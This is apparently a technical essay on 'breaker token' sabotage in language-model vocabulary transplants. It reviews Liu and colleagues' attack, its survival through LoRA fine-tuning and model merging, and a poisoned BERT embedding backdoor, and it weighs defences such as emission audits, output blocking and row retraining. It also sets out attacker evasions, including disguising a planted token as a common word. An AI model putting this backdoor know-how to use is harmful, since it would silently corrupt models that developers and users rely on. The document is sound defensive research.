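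| 0.01% | 0.03 | 29,956 |

A test with 256 prompts would miss a token with a 0.1% emission rate about three times out of four, yet a service that answers a million requests a day would produce that token in about a thousand of its responses. Missing it matters little if the attacker wants to make the service useless, but he can recognise a model by a hidden mark that appears only occasionally.

Liu and colleagues' own prompts would have been enough to expose the breaker token in 18 of their 20 pairs of small models, where it appeared at least once in the receiving model's 768 responses. In the other two pairs it never appeared, so the attack had failed on those prompts. But a token that appears in three responses out of 256 is easy to overlook among thousands of other tokens unless the developer knows what to expect.

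The paper's rule for spotting such a token is to subtract its emission rate before the transplant from its rate afterwards. The subtraction changes nothing for new tokens, because the original model doesn't have them and their earlier rate is always zero. A harmless new token for a common word would therefore show the same jump as a breaker token. A developer can fix this by splitting the original model's responses with the new tokenizer and counting the new tokens there. The token for a word that was common before the transplant should also be common afterwards.

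Counting token numbers is safer than searching the decoded text. The attacker can give the token a text of invisible characters, or register it as a special token, a type normally used for markers such as the end of a response. According to Forgather's *Add-Tokens Configuration*, a guide to adding tokens to a model, a common decoding option leaves special tokens out of the text. Liu and colleagues searched the decoded text, which suited their own tokens but could miss one that the decoder removes.

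Sampling settings also affect whether a token appears. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so a token with a 5% probability at every position would never appear if another token is always ahead of it. At temperature one, the same token would appear in almost every 256-token response. The audit's recommended temperatures are 0, 0.7 and 1, and a developer should include the settings that the service will use. The almost empty prompt is easy to add, but it tests the token against only one hidden state at the start of the response.

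### Tokens that respond to rare contexts

The emission rate can depend strongly on the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, a breaker token from Qwen2-0.5B appeared in 77% of responses to math problems but only 14% of responses to general instructions. Liu and colleagues aimed their tokens at the receiving model's average hidden state, which is why they work across many subjects. They note that the same mathematics applies to other targets, such as hidden states typical of one task, but report no experiments with tokens aimed at those targets.

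Suppose a token appears in every response about one medical condition, and one prompt in 500 concerns that condition. A random sample of 256 prompts has a 60% chance of including none about the condition, so the test would probably miss the token. With 59 prompts about the condition, a developer would have a 95% chance of catching a token that appears in only 5% of the responses to them. It therefore makes sense to draw a fixed number of prompts from each subject and language the service will handle, and to calculate mean probabilities for each group separately. A developer can do this for known uses, but cannot list every context an attacker might choose.

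Trigger inversion could help search for the rest. Researchers developed it for backdoors, where a defender suspects a certain output and searches for the input that causes it. For a transplant, the defender would start from a new token and adjust a prompt step by step to raise the token's score. No experiment has shown that this works for breaker tokens, and running a separate search for each of 40,000 new rows would take a lot of compute.

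A version of this test that needs less computation reuses the hidden states from the score check. For each new token, a developer can list the passages where it scores highest and read a few of them. A Portuguese word should score highest in Portuguese text where it would fit. If it scores highest in English medical questions, the row warrants closer inspection. Finding a prompt where the token scores high is little evidence of sabotage on its own, because any useful token must outscore all other tokens in some contexts.

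### Comparing benchmarks before and after

Developers often run benchmarks after a transplant anyway, and some breaker tokens do enough damage to show up in the results. Liu and colleagues tested the original model, a clean transplant and a transplant with the breaker token. They measured perplexity on WikiText and accuracy on several tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Each accuracy column compares the clean transplant with the sabotaged one.

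| Donor → receiving model | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: clean transplant | Perplexity: with breaker token | LAMBADA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B → Qwen2-0.5B | 18.0 | 43.0 | 734.9 | 41% → 2% | 34% → 34% |
| Ministral-3B → Qwen3-0.6B | 26.2 | 107.0 | 446.5 | 34% → 10% | 42% → 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-3-1B | 29.1 | 35.4 | 50.2 | 42% → 31% | 39% → 39% |
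| Ministral-3B → Gemma-3-1B | 29.1 | 85.4 | 87.5 | 36% → 35% | 28% → 28% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Gemma-2-2B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 28.8 | 22% → 21% | 31% → 31% |

Anyone who measured the first model's perplexity would decide not to deploy it. In the last two pairs, the breaker token hardly changed any result, although it appeared in 79% and 88% of responses to the prompt set where it was most frequent.

The softmax explains the difference. If a new token takes a share q of the probability at every position, it multiplies the probability of each correct token by 1 − q, so perplexity per token rises by a factor of 1/(1 − q). The breaker token must take about nine tenths of the probability to raise perplexity 17-fold, as in the first pair. With a share of 1%, it raises perplexity by only about 1% but still appears in 92% of 256-token responses. The last pair, whose perplexity rose by 1.4%, fits this pattern.

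MMLU is a particularly poor choice for this purpose. Evaluation programs usually compare the model's scores for the four answer letters and take the highest. A new token reduces the probability of all four by the same proportion, so their order and the accuracy stay the same. Even in the first pair, where LAMBADA accuracy fell almost to zero, MMLU accuracy did not change. LAMBADA accuracy falls because the correct word counts only if it is the model's first choice, and a strong breaker token takes that place.

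Liu and colleagues list six model pairs to show that the attack also works when the transplanted model remains usable. In these pairs, a clean transplant raises perplexity by no more than 25% and lowers accuracy by no more than two percentage points, while the breaker token appears in more than 90% of responses to at least one prompt set. They apply the perplexity and accuracy limits only to the clean transplant. In one of the six, Gemma-3-1B with Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, the breaker token raised perplexity from 35 to 50 and cut LAMBADA accuracy by 11 points. The list shows that a pair can be compatible and still vulnerable, but not that benchmarks would miss the sabotage.

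False alarms are the bigger problem. In the audit, any statistically significant loss in answer quality is a reason to stop, but according to a later passage, minor losses may be acceptable. In 16 of the 20 pairs of small models, a clean transplant raised perplexity by more than 25%. A strict rule would reject most clean transplants, but a lenient one would also accept the last two models in the table.

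A comparison with a clean transplant would be more informative. A developer who has only the altered donor might find the publisher's original version and repeat the transplant with that. He could also work out the effect of leaving out one new token at a time. On text that doesn't contain the token τ, leaving it out divides every other token's probability by 1 − P(τ), so he can calculate the effect from the stored probabilities from the score check without running the benchmark again.

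### Reconstruction error

Liu and colleagues name reconstruction error as another possible check on added rows, but do not describe or test one. If OMP gives the anchor rows dⱼ the weights αⱼ, the relative error for a donor row d is

e = ‖d − Σ αⱼdⱼ‖ / ‖d‖

Rejecting rows with a large error in the donor would catch poor reconstructions but would probably miss breaker tokens made for OMP. If the anchors describe a token badly in the donor, there is little reason to trust the row that the same weights produce in the receiving model. But Liu and colleagues made the breaker rows from anchors, so the tool should be able to reproduce them almost perfectly. An ordinary row usually leaves a larger error, because 64 anchors cover at most 64 dimensions in a model with 2,048 numbers per row.

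A better rule would therefore flag unusually small errors as well as large ones. It would also raise false alarms, such as on unused placeholder tokens, whose rows are often so similar that one used as an anchor can reproduce another almost exactly. An attacker who expects the rule could also make the fit less exact. The theorem Liu and colleagues use to show that OMP recovers the attacker's weights allows some error in the donor's row. Nobody has compared the errors of ordinary rows and breaker tokens, so there is no basis yet for choosing a threshold.

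The check also depends on the transplant method. CLP and FOCUS choose weights by similarity and are not designed to reproduce the donor's row, so a large remainder with either method is weak evidence of sabotage.

### A diagnostic for pairs of models

A developer might also want to know in advance which pairs of models are vulnerable. Liu and colleagues suggest a measure based on the generalised singular value decomposition (GSVD), which compares two matrices that act on the same inputs, in this case the anchor weights. One matrix produces a row in the receiving model, and the other produces the part of the donor's row that lies in the donor's principal subspace, the few directions in which its hidden states vary most.

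The GSVD breaks the possible weights down into basic patterns. Each pattern has a strength a in the receiving model and a strength c in the donor's principal subspace. An attacker wants patterns with a high ratio a/c, because they produce a long row in the receiving model but only a small component in the donor's principal subspace, where the donor would respond to it.

The earlier example with two anchors shows the calculation, if the whole donor row counts as visible. The two patterns are the difference between the anchors, which served as the new row there, and their sum:

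| Pattern | Squared length in receiving model | Squared length in donor | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor minus second | 3.2 | 0.08 | 6.3 |
| First anchor plus second | 0.8 | 3.92 | 0.45 |

If the receiving model's anchors were an exact rotated copy of the donor's, both ratios would be 1. Where c is zero, the ratio is infinite and the pattern leaves no trace in the donor's principal subspace. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach a row without leaving a trace there exactly when the row is a combination of these patterns. How close the attacker can get to a chosen target, such as the average hidden state, depends on how much of the target lies outside these combinations.

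Liu and colleagues propose a measure called "GSVD asymmetry energy", but give no formula for it under that name, no threshold and no measured values. They also state that a pair's emission rates depend on factors that the geometry does not capture. The calculation applies to one fixed set of anchors, and there are far too many possible sets of 64 to check all of them. Even a reliable value would describe only the opportunity for sabotage in a pair, so a developer would still have to test the new rows. The measure may be more useful to designers of transplant tools who want to compare methods.

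### Blocking new tokens from the output

A developer can also stop the model from producing new tokens that the service doesn't need. The program sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a probability of zero. If the only change to a model is one added token, blocking it restores the original probabilities exactly, as long as the token doesn't occur in the prompt. The developer doesn't have to know whether a token is sabotaged, and can split a large sample of suitable responses with the new tokenizer and block every new token that never occurs in them.

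Blocking a model from generating useful new tokens removes much of the reason for moving the vocabulary. Liquid AI reports that its enlarged vocabulary needs about 2.6 times fewer tokens for Vietnamese, and estimates that text generation on users' devices becomes 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai. Its new rows did not come from a donor, so it had no need to block them. A transplanted model with all its new tokens blocked would lose this gain in generation speed, though its prompts would still be shorter.

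Blocking a token does less harm in speculative decoding. Doing so in the small drafting model can slow generation but doesn't affect the quality of the final text, which depends on the large model.

An attacker can try to get around a list of allowed tokens by giving his token a text that occurs in normal responses, such as a common word or a mild insult. The token would then stay available, and only its excessive frequency would reveal it. Blocking the output also leaves the input row in place, so if a user types the token's text, the tokenizer still selects the new token and the model processes the attacker's row. To prevent this, the developer has to remove the token from the tokenizer, which also loses the benefit of shorter prompts.

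## Fine-tuning and merging after the transfer

After a transplant, developers often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a task, or merge it with a related model. Either step might remove a breaker token even if nobody has inspected the new rows. Liu and colleagues tested both. After fine-tuning, the token appeared rarely on some kinds of prompt but still appeared often on others. Merging had almost no effect.

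### How LoRA can lower a token's score

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. A higher rank lets training change the matrix in more ways. The constant α scales the addition.

They trained such additions for seven matrices in every layer. Four belong to the attention mechanism, which lets each position draw on earlier text, and three to the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. They did not train the embedding tables, so the breaker token's row u stayed the same, and training could lower the token's score h · u only by changing the hidden state h.

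Training does push h in a helpful direction. To make the correct next token t more likely, it tries to move h along

uₜ − Σₛ P(s)uₛ.

The sum includes the breaker token τ, which contributes −P(τ)u. The more probable the token is, the harder training pushes the hidden state away from the token's row. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning raises the scores of valid tokens until they exceed the breaker token's score. The formula implies that training also lowers the breaker token's score.

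However, the push weakens as the token becomes rarer. If the token takes a share q of the probability, removing it lowers the training loss by −ln(1 − q) per position. That is 2.3 for a share of 90% but only 0.01 for a share of 1%, even though a token with a 1% share still appears in most long responses. Training also pushes hidden states away from the breaker row only on the training text. Hidden states on other text may change too, but not necessarily in that direction.

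Sampling settings can exclude a breaker token that fine-tuning has not fully suppressed. Liu and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. When fine-tuning makes a model more certain, a few tokens fill that 90%, and a token with a 1% share is excluded. On unfamiliar text the model stays less certain, so the breaker token is more likely to remain among the candidates. This could explain part of the uneven pattern in the results, but it is untested.

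### Three training sets and ten kinds of prompt

The revised paper's fine-tuning study covers two receiving models, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, each with a breaker token from Ministral-3B. Liu and colleagues trained each model on 5,000 examples from one of three sets: Alpaca (general instructions), CodeAlpaca (programming instructions) or GSM8K. They used rank 16, made 50 passes, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

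They then measured the emission rate on ten kinds of prompt, with 256 prompts of each kind except HumanEval, which has 164. The column headings give the receiving model and its training set. A dash means there is no figure.

| Test prompts | Qwen2, Alpaca | Qwen2, CodeAlpaca | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen3, Alpaca | Qwen3, CodeAlpaca | Qwen3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
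| Medical Flashcards | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
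| HumanEval (programming) | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| WikiText (continuing an article) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In Qwen2, training on Alpaca almost eliminated the token from responses to Alpaca prompts and medical flashcards, but it stayed in nearly every response to WikiText and XSum prompts. The same training worked on many more prompt sets in Qwen3. The token appeared in 14% of responses or fewer on seven of the nine sets with reported figures, including 3% on GSM8K and 8% on TriviaQA, but it still appeared in 87% on WikiText. Averaged over the nine sets, the token appeared in 54% of Qwen2's responses and 18% of Qwen3's.

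Liu and colleagues conclude that LoRA suppresses the token only on prompts whose distribution matches the training set. This fits the models trained on GSM8K, where the rate fell to about zero on GSM8K prompts and stayed at 0.35 or higher on all others. The conclusion is too strong for models trained on the two instruction sets, especially Qwen3, where training on CodeAlpaca suppressed the token on math problems as thoroughly as training on math did.

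The form of a prompt may affect suppression more than its subject does. Qwen2 trained on CodeAlpaca still produced the token in 48% of responses to HumanEval's programming problems, but in only 7% of responses to medical flashcards. CodeAlpaca's examples are written as instructions, like Alpaca's, whereas HumanEval gives the model the beginning of a function to complete. WikiText, where suppression was weak in every case, gives it a passage to continue and contains no request.

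Shorter responses may also explain some of the low rates. A model trained on short answers learns to stop early, which gives the token fewer chances to appear. With a constant probability of 0.1% per position, a token appears in about 5% of 50-token responses but 23% of 256-token responses. Comparing the token's mean probability per position would separate the effect of response length from a change in the token's probability.

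The zero for Qwen2 on GSM8K probably slightly understates how often the model emits the token. Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint for the GSM8K models by accuracy on the GSM8K test problems, and a model that inserts stray tokens into its calculations is likely to get fewer problems right. This favours checkpoints that rarely emit the token on those problems.

Failed training does not explain the high rates elsewhere. The fine-tuned Qwen2 models did about as well as the original model on instruction tasks. Training on GSM8K improved Qwen2's math but raised its perplexity on other kinds of text. Liu and colleagues had no results from an untouched Qwen3 model for comparison.

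Fine-tuning that only partly suppresses a breaker token can hide it from the tests a developer is most likely to run. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen2 on Alpaca and then tests it with similar instructions would see the token in about 8 of 256 responses, which is easy to miss. If they asked the model to summarise news articles, they would see it in about 243 of 256. Prompt tests should therefore also include formats that the training set lacks.

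Two small models with the same donor are limited evidence for general conclusions. In the Qwen2 pair, the token was also strong enough to ruin the model's perplexity before fine-tuning. A weaker token might be easier to suppress because it starts closer to the point where sampling excludes it, but it might also be harder to suppress because training pushes less against it.

### Higher ranks suppressed more

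Liu and colleagues repeated the Alpaca training of Qwen2 at four ranks. They consider 8 and 16 standard, and 32 and 64 unusually high for a model of this size.

| Test prompts | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Medical Flashcards | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
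| SQuAD v2 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| XSum | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| WikiText | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The rates on WikiText and XSum stayed above 0.80 at every rank, but the rate on TruthfulQA was 0.72 at rank 32 and 0.51 at rank 64. In their summary of these results, they wrongly state that all three rates stayed above 0.80 at every rank.

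The error matters because they use the summary to argue that a higher rank does not extend suppression to prompts far from the training set. The average over all ten prompt sets fell from 0.60 at rank 8 to 0.31 at rank 64, and HumanEval, which is very different from Alpaca, fell from 0.79 to 0.15. The higher rank clearly helped in this model, although the token still appeared in most responses to the two hardest sets. The results do not show whether ranks above 64, or training all the attention and feed-forward weights directly, would suppress the token completely.

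Because the sweep kept α at 32, raising the rank from 8 to 64 also lowered the factor α/r that multiplies the added matrices, from 4 to 0.5. A developer therefore can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the rank alone.

### The claims in the first version

In the first version of the paper, fine-tuning looked like a much better defence. Liu and colleagues trained on only 500 Alpaca examples for five passes, again at rank 16, and report that the emission rate on Alpaca, SQuAD v2 and GSM8K prompts dropped to near zero after the first pass. The revised results for Qwen3 after Alpaca training are similar, with rates of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.03 on the same sets, but Qwen2's rates are far higher, at 0.69 on SQuAD v2 and 0.70 on GSM8K. It isn't clear why Qwen2 emitted the token so much more often after training on ten times as many examples. The first version also didn't test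 WikiText or XSum prompts, so it could not have found the high rates there.

Liu and colleagues still claimed "structural persistence against fine-tuning and weight merging" in the abstract of the first version. To support this, they multiplied the token's row by 1.2, 1.5 or 2 after fine-tuning. The receiving model then began to produce the token again, while the donor almost never did, even with the row doubled. They concluded that fine-tuning had suppressed the attack without erasing it.

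The experiment shows that the row still pointed in a direction that scored well, but LoRA usually doesn't change the embedding tables, so the row would have survived anyway. The attacker can't lengthen the row after training. He could publish a longer row from the start, but that would make the token more probable during fine-tuning, and training would suppress it more strongly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such a token would survive.

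The revised paper's evidence is stronger because the token keeps its original length, without any boost. It supports a narrower claim, that LoRA can leave a breaker token active on kinds of prompt the training set doesn't cover.

### Why merging left the token in place

Merging seems promising because it dilutes anything present in only one of the models. If a developer averages a sabotaged model with a clean one, each altered weight should move halfway back to its clean value.

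Liu and colleagues tried this on two pairs. They merged the sabotaged Gemma-3-1B, an instruction-tuned model with a breaker token from Gemma-2-2B, with the version of Gemma-3-1B from before instruction tuning. They merged the sabotaged Qwen2-0.5B, with its token from Ministral-3B, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. They used three methods:

- Linear merging takes a weighted average of the two models' weights.
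- SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of weights. Liu and colleagues took the midpoint.
- TIES works with each model's differences from a common starting model. It normally drops the smallest differences, settles conflicts between positive and negative ones, and averages those that agree.

The methods made no visible difference to the emission rate:

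| Receiving model | Merging method | SQuAD v2 | Alpaca | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | linear, SLERP or TIES | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | linear, SLERP or TIES | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

A rate of 0.996 means that 255 of 256 responses contained the token. The donors produced the token in at most one response per prompt set.

The breaker token survived because the merge copied its row unchanged from the sabotaged model. The clean model has no such token, so there was no second row to average with. In the first version, Liu and colleagues explain that the merged model keeps the sabotaged tokenizer to preserve the token. In the revision, they add that the row is an exact copy, which makes the result much easier to interpret.

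Liu and colleagues argue that the outcome was still not certain in advance. Merging changes the rest of the model, so the hidden states change too, and the copied row might no longer have scored high with them. This is fair, but the test was mild. Both clean models are close relatives of the models they were merged with, so their average hidden states probably point in similar directions. They also ran TIES at a density of 1.0, so it dropped none of the differences, and the three methods were more alike than one would expect from their names.

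The emission rate is also too coarse to show whether merging weakened the token. A constant probability of about 2% per position produces an emission rate of 0.996 in 256-token responses. In the Qwen2 pair, the token had received roughly 90% of the probability on WikiText. Merging could have cut that to 2% without changing the table. Mean probabilities or perplexity would show the difference, but the weakened token would still appear in almost every response.

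### Merge rules for rows that only one model has

Mergekit, the most common merging tool, also copies rows by default. According to its *Tools for merging pre-trained large language models*, if one model lacks a token, the program gives it the other model's row for that token. Averaging the two identical rows during the merge then leaves the row unchanged.

A different rule could supply another row c for the clean model. A linear merge in equal parts would then give the token the row (u + c)/2 and the score

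(h · u + h · c)/2.

If c is all zeros, the score is halved. In the earlier example with two anchors, the new token's score would fall from 4 to 2 and its probability from 88% to 50%. Halving a score s divides the token's odds against all other tokens by exp(s/2), which is about 150 for a score of 10 and 22,000 for a score of 20. Filling the gap with the average of the clean model's rows would instead move the token's score halfway towards the average score.

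Such a rule can't distinguish a breaker token from a useful one. After a full transplant, the clean model lacks every token that came only from the donor, so the rule would weaken all of them. A Portuguese word with a score of 20 in the right context would lose as much as a breaker token with the same score. The developer would get some protection, but the model would rarely use its new vocabulary.

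Leaving out unmatched tokens is simpler. mergekit lets the developer choose which vocabulary the merged model receives. By default it combines all the vocabularies, but the developer can name the clean model as the base and keep only its vocabulary. This removes the breaker token and every other token that the transplant added. It may suit a developer who wanted the transplanted model's other weights, but it gives up the larger vocabulary.

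The program also accepts a separate source for a single token, so a developer who already suspects a token can override its row. A more useful general rule might be to build c from the clean model's rows for the pieces of the token's text. Averaging would still keep half of the attacker's score, which is a reason to replace the suspect row completely or retrain it. Liu and colleagues did not test any of these rules.

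## Retraining or replacing the new rows

LoRA fine-tuning and merging did not change the row that the transplant tool had made for the breaker token. A developer can change that row directly by training it on text or replacing it with values derived from the receiving model. Liu and colleagues suggest retraining the embeddings as one defence, but they did not test it and do not claim that the attack survives it. The mathematics of training gives a fairly clear idea of what to expect, and research on adding new tokens shows the drawbacks of each option.

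### What training does to an output row

During training, a model predicts each next token of a text. With the last hidden state h and the output rows uₛ, the loss at a position where t is the correct token is

−ln P(t) = ln Σₛ exp(h · uₛ) − h · uₜ.

To see how the loss depends on the new token's output row u, take the derivative with respect to u. The logarithm of the sum contributes P(τ)h. The last term contributes −h if the new token τ is the correct one, and nothing otherwise. The gradient is therefore

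(P(τ) − y)h,

where y is 1 if τ is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the simplest form of training, a step of size η changes the row to

u − η(P(τ) − y)h.

A training step moves a token's row towards the hidden state at positions where the token is correct and away from it at all others. The move away is larger when the model gave the token more probability. If a breaker token's text never occurs in the training data, training only pushes its row away, as with the unused tokens that the Magikarp scanner looks for.

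In the earlier example with two anchors, the new token's row in the receiving model is (1.6, −0.8). With the hidden state (2, −1), the token scores 4 and has a probability of 88%. Suppose the first anchor is always the correct token, the step size is 0.1, and training changes only the new token's row. The first step subtracts 0.1 × 0.88 × (2, −1), which leaves a row of about (1.42, −0.71) and a score of 3.56. The table shows the effect of further training on the same hidden state. The last column assumes that the token has the same probability at every position.

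| Training steps | Probability per position | Chance of appearing in a 256-token response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 28% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 5% |

Once the token is rare, its probability after n steps is about 1/(η‖h‖²n), so making it ten times rarer takes ten times as much training. These step counts don't apply to real models, where one step covers thousands of positions and optimisers such as AdamW rescale small gradients. But a short run can leave a token that looks suppressed at any single position but still appears in most long responses.

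### Contexts that the training text lacks

A step on one hidden state h changes the token's score in another context h′ by

−ηP(τ)(h · h′).

The protection carries over only to the extent that the two hidden states point in similar directions. In the example, suppose the training text produces only the hidden state (1, 2), which is at right angles to (2, −1). The token has a probability of about 16% in that state, so training changes its row, but its score for (2, −1) stays at exactly 4 however long the training lasts.

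Hidden states from real text cover many directions, but unevenly. In plain gradient descent, every change to the row is a weighted sum of hidden states from the training text, so the row barely changes in directions that are rare in that text. This should matter little for the breaker tokens that Liu and colleagues built, because they aimed them at the receiving model's average hidden state, and almost any varied text has hidden states with a component in that direction. But a token aimed at one medical condition could survive training on text that never mentions medicine.

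Changing the new rows directly may work better than LoRA, because a change to a token's row affects its score in every context at once. LoRA left the row fixed and had to shift the hidden states of each kind of text away from it. Nobody has compared the two methods on breaker tokens.

Training can also correct a breaker token that has an ordinary word as its text, which a list of allowed tokens would let through. In that case the token is sometimes correct, and training pulls its row up at those positions and pushes it down at the others. The pushes and pulls balance when

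Σ P(τ)h = Σ yh,

with both sums running over all positions in the training text. A token that the model predicts far more often than it occurs can't satisfy this, so training keeps lowering it.

The formula applies to any token that is never the correct next token, whether or not it was sabotaged. If the developer trains only on English text, for example, training also pushes down the rows of useful new Hindi tokens. The training text therefore has to cover the languages and subjects that the new vocabulary is for, and the developer has to split it with the new tokenizer so that the new tokens occur in it.

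### Input rows and shared rows

An input row has a gradient of zero unless its token occurs in the training text. Training on text without the breaker token therefore leaves the attacker's input row unchanged, apart from any weight decay.

*Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that this matters in practice. The paper describes an attack on BERT, a language model used there to classify texts such as film reviews. The attack changed only the input row of a rare string such as "cf" and kept the row's length the same. Inserting the string into a sentence then made the model give that sentence the attacker's chosen label, while results on ordinary sentences hardly changed.

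The researchers then fine-tuned the altered models on clean reviews, as a user would. The attack still succeeded in 98.3% to 100% of cases across four combinations of datasets, compared with 7% to 9% for clean models. An older method that retrains all of a model's weights on poisoned data did equally well in most combinations but succeeded in only 34.6% of cases in one. The altered row probably survived because clean reviews rarely contain strings like "cf", and the row gets zero gradient from text without its token.

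This experiment is a precedent only for the input row, because a classifier has no output row for each word. For a breaker token, it suggests that training could stop the model from producing the token but leave the attacker's input row in place, to be used whenever someone types the token's text. Yang and colleagues recommend inserting every rare word into a few clean sentences and checking whether the model's accuracy collapses. A developer could adapt this to a transplant by inserting each new token into ordinary prompts and comparing the responses.

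If a model uses one row for both input and output, the two gradients add up, so the row changes even when the token never occurs. In the example, 10,000 steps turn the row from (1.6, −0.8) into about (−2.6, 1.3), which points the opposite way. A model with shared rows would also use this new vector to represent the token in its input, even though no training step had made it a good representation of anything. This is harmless for a breaker token that nobody needs, but it could spoil a useful token that is missing from the training text.

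### Continued training from the transplanted rows

The least disruptive option is to keep the transplanted rows and train them further. The rows start from the donor's values, whose influence fades only as training proceeds.

An accident with new vocabulary provides some evidence that runaway tokens fade. In *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, Hewitt (2021) added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the smallest version of GPT-2. The Hugging Face library filled the new rows with small random numbers, its default at the time. The model then continued a sentence about dogs with nothing but "Aragorn" and "Frodo". The ordinary tokens all had large negative scores, while the new tokens scored higher, at about 0, because their rows were close to zero.

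When Hewitt fine-tuned models with such rows on Wikipedia text, the first steps only lowered the probability of the new words. He measured perplexity, not how often the new words still appeared, so his result doesn't show how completely the training suppressed them. Whether the accident happens also depends on the model. GPT-2 Large did not have the problem, and in two model pairs that Liu and colleagues tested, tokens with random rows never appeared in the output.

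Goddard and Fernandes Neto continued training a model after an OMP transplant, but their experiment included no sabotaged tokens. They gave Llama 3 1B the vocabulary of Qwen 2.5, then trained it on two billion tokens of text. The training improved its WikiText result from 0.716 to 0.673 bits per byte, close to the original model's 0.661, and raised its MMLU score from 36.4% to 37.3%. It also took far more computation than the transplant.

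The OMP rows needed a learning rate less than a tenth of that used for the other methods. The researchers suggest that these rows were already well placed and sensitive to large updates. A low rate protects good rows, but it also preserves more of a sabotaged one. After training on English text, the model's score on XNLI, a multilingual test, fell slightly from 34.3% to 33.9%, and the cause is unclear.

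The training text has to be trustworthy too. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) describes an attack that alters a training corpus to move the embeddings of chosen words. Filtering that removed most of the corpus did not stop the attack.

### Replacing a row with an average

Replacing the row removes the donor's values immediately and needs no training data. If the new output row is the average of all n existing output rows, its score is the average of their scores. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so

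exp(h · u) ≤ (1/n) Σₛ exp(h · uₛ).

Hewitt uses this to show that the new token increases the softmax denominator by at most a fraction 1/n, where n is the size of the original vocabulary. If the token has not yet occurred in the text, its probability is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the prompt. For a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, this limit is 0.0007% per position, so the token would appear in at most about 0.17% of 256-token responses.

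A row reset to an average carries no meaning, which matters little if the developer resets one suspicious token and keeps the others. Resetting every new row does more harm, since averages did worse than OMP in the earlier comparison on Mistral NeMo. The limit on probability also applies to each token separately, so 41,000 such rows could together take a noticeable share of the total probability.

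A more informative replacement is the average of the receiving model's rows for the pieces of the token's text. By the same inequality, the new token's probability can't exceed the average probability of its pieces. This replacement doesn't use the donor's vectors, but the attacker still chose the text and therefore the pieces. If all the pieces are very common, the new token can be common too. A developer should at least look for such texts, or train the output rows afterwards.

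*An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models* gives a theoretical argument for starting new rows inside the convex hull of the existing ones, meaning at a weighted average of them. This is good advice for avoiding accidents, but it isn't enough to prevent sabotage, because CLP and FOCUS also produce weighted averages of the receiving model's rows, and Liu and colleagues built working breaker tokens for both. Averages over all rows or over a token's pieces are safer because the donor's row doesn't affect the weights.

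### Relearning a row from its pieces

The meaning of a word often isn't in the rows of its pieces. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, give the example of "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into "pal", "at" and "able". The model builds up the meaning of the whole word as it processes the pieces through its layers. Their method, which was earlier called AweDist, transfers the result into a single input row:

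1. Collect up to 25 short passages that contain the new token's text.
2. Run the receiving model on them with the text split into its old pieces, and store the last hidden states at the positions after the word.
3. Run it again with the new token in place of the pieces.
4. Adjust the token's input row to reduce the mean squared difference between the two sets of hidden states. Keep all other weights fixed.

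The method uses no donor values if it starts from the average of the pieces. The starting point matters because the training is so short. In a test on three models, the average score on medical benchmarks was 64.6% when training started from random rows and 66.3% when it started from the pieces. A developer who started from the transplanted row would therefore probably keep some of the attacker's influence.

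If no suitable texts are available, the receiving model can generate the passages itself, with only a slight loss in quality. On one H100 graphics processor, the method learned 2,500 rows in under ten minutes. At that rate, the 41,000 rows that OMP computed in 74 seconds would take just under three hours.

The table shows average results as percentages. The medical and French tests are multiple-choice. For the definitions, models defined the new medical terms and a larger model judged the answers. "Next-token training" means training only the new rows, on the same passages and from the same starting point.

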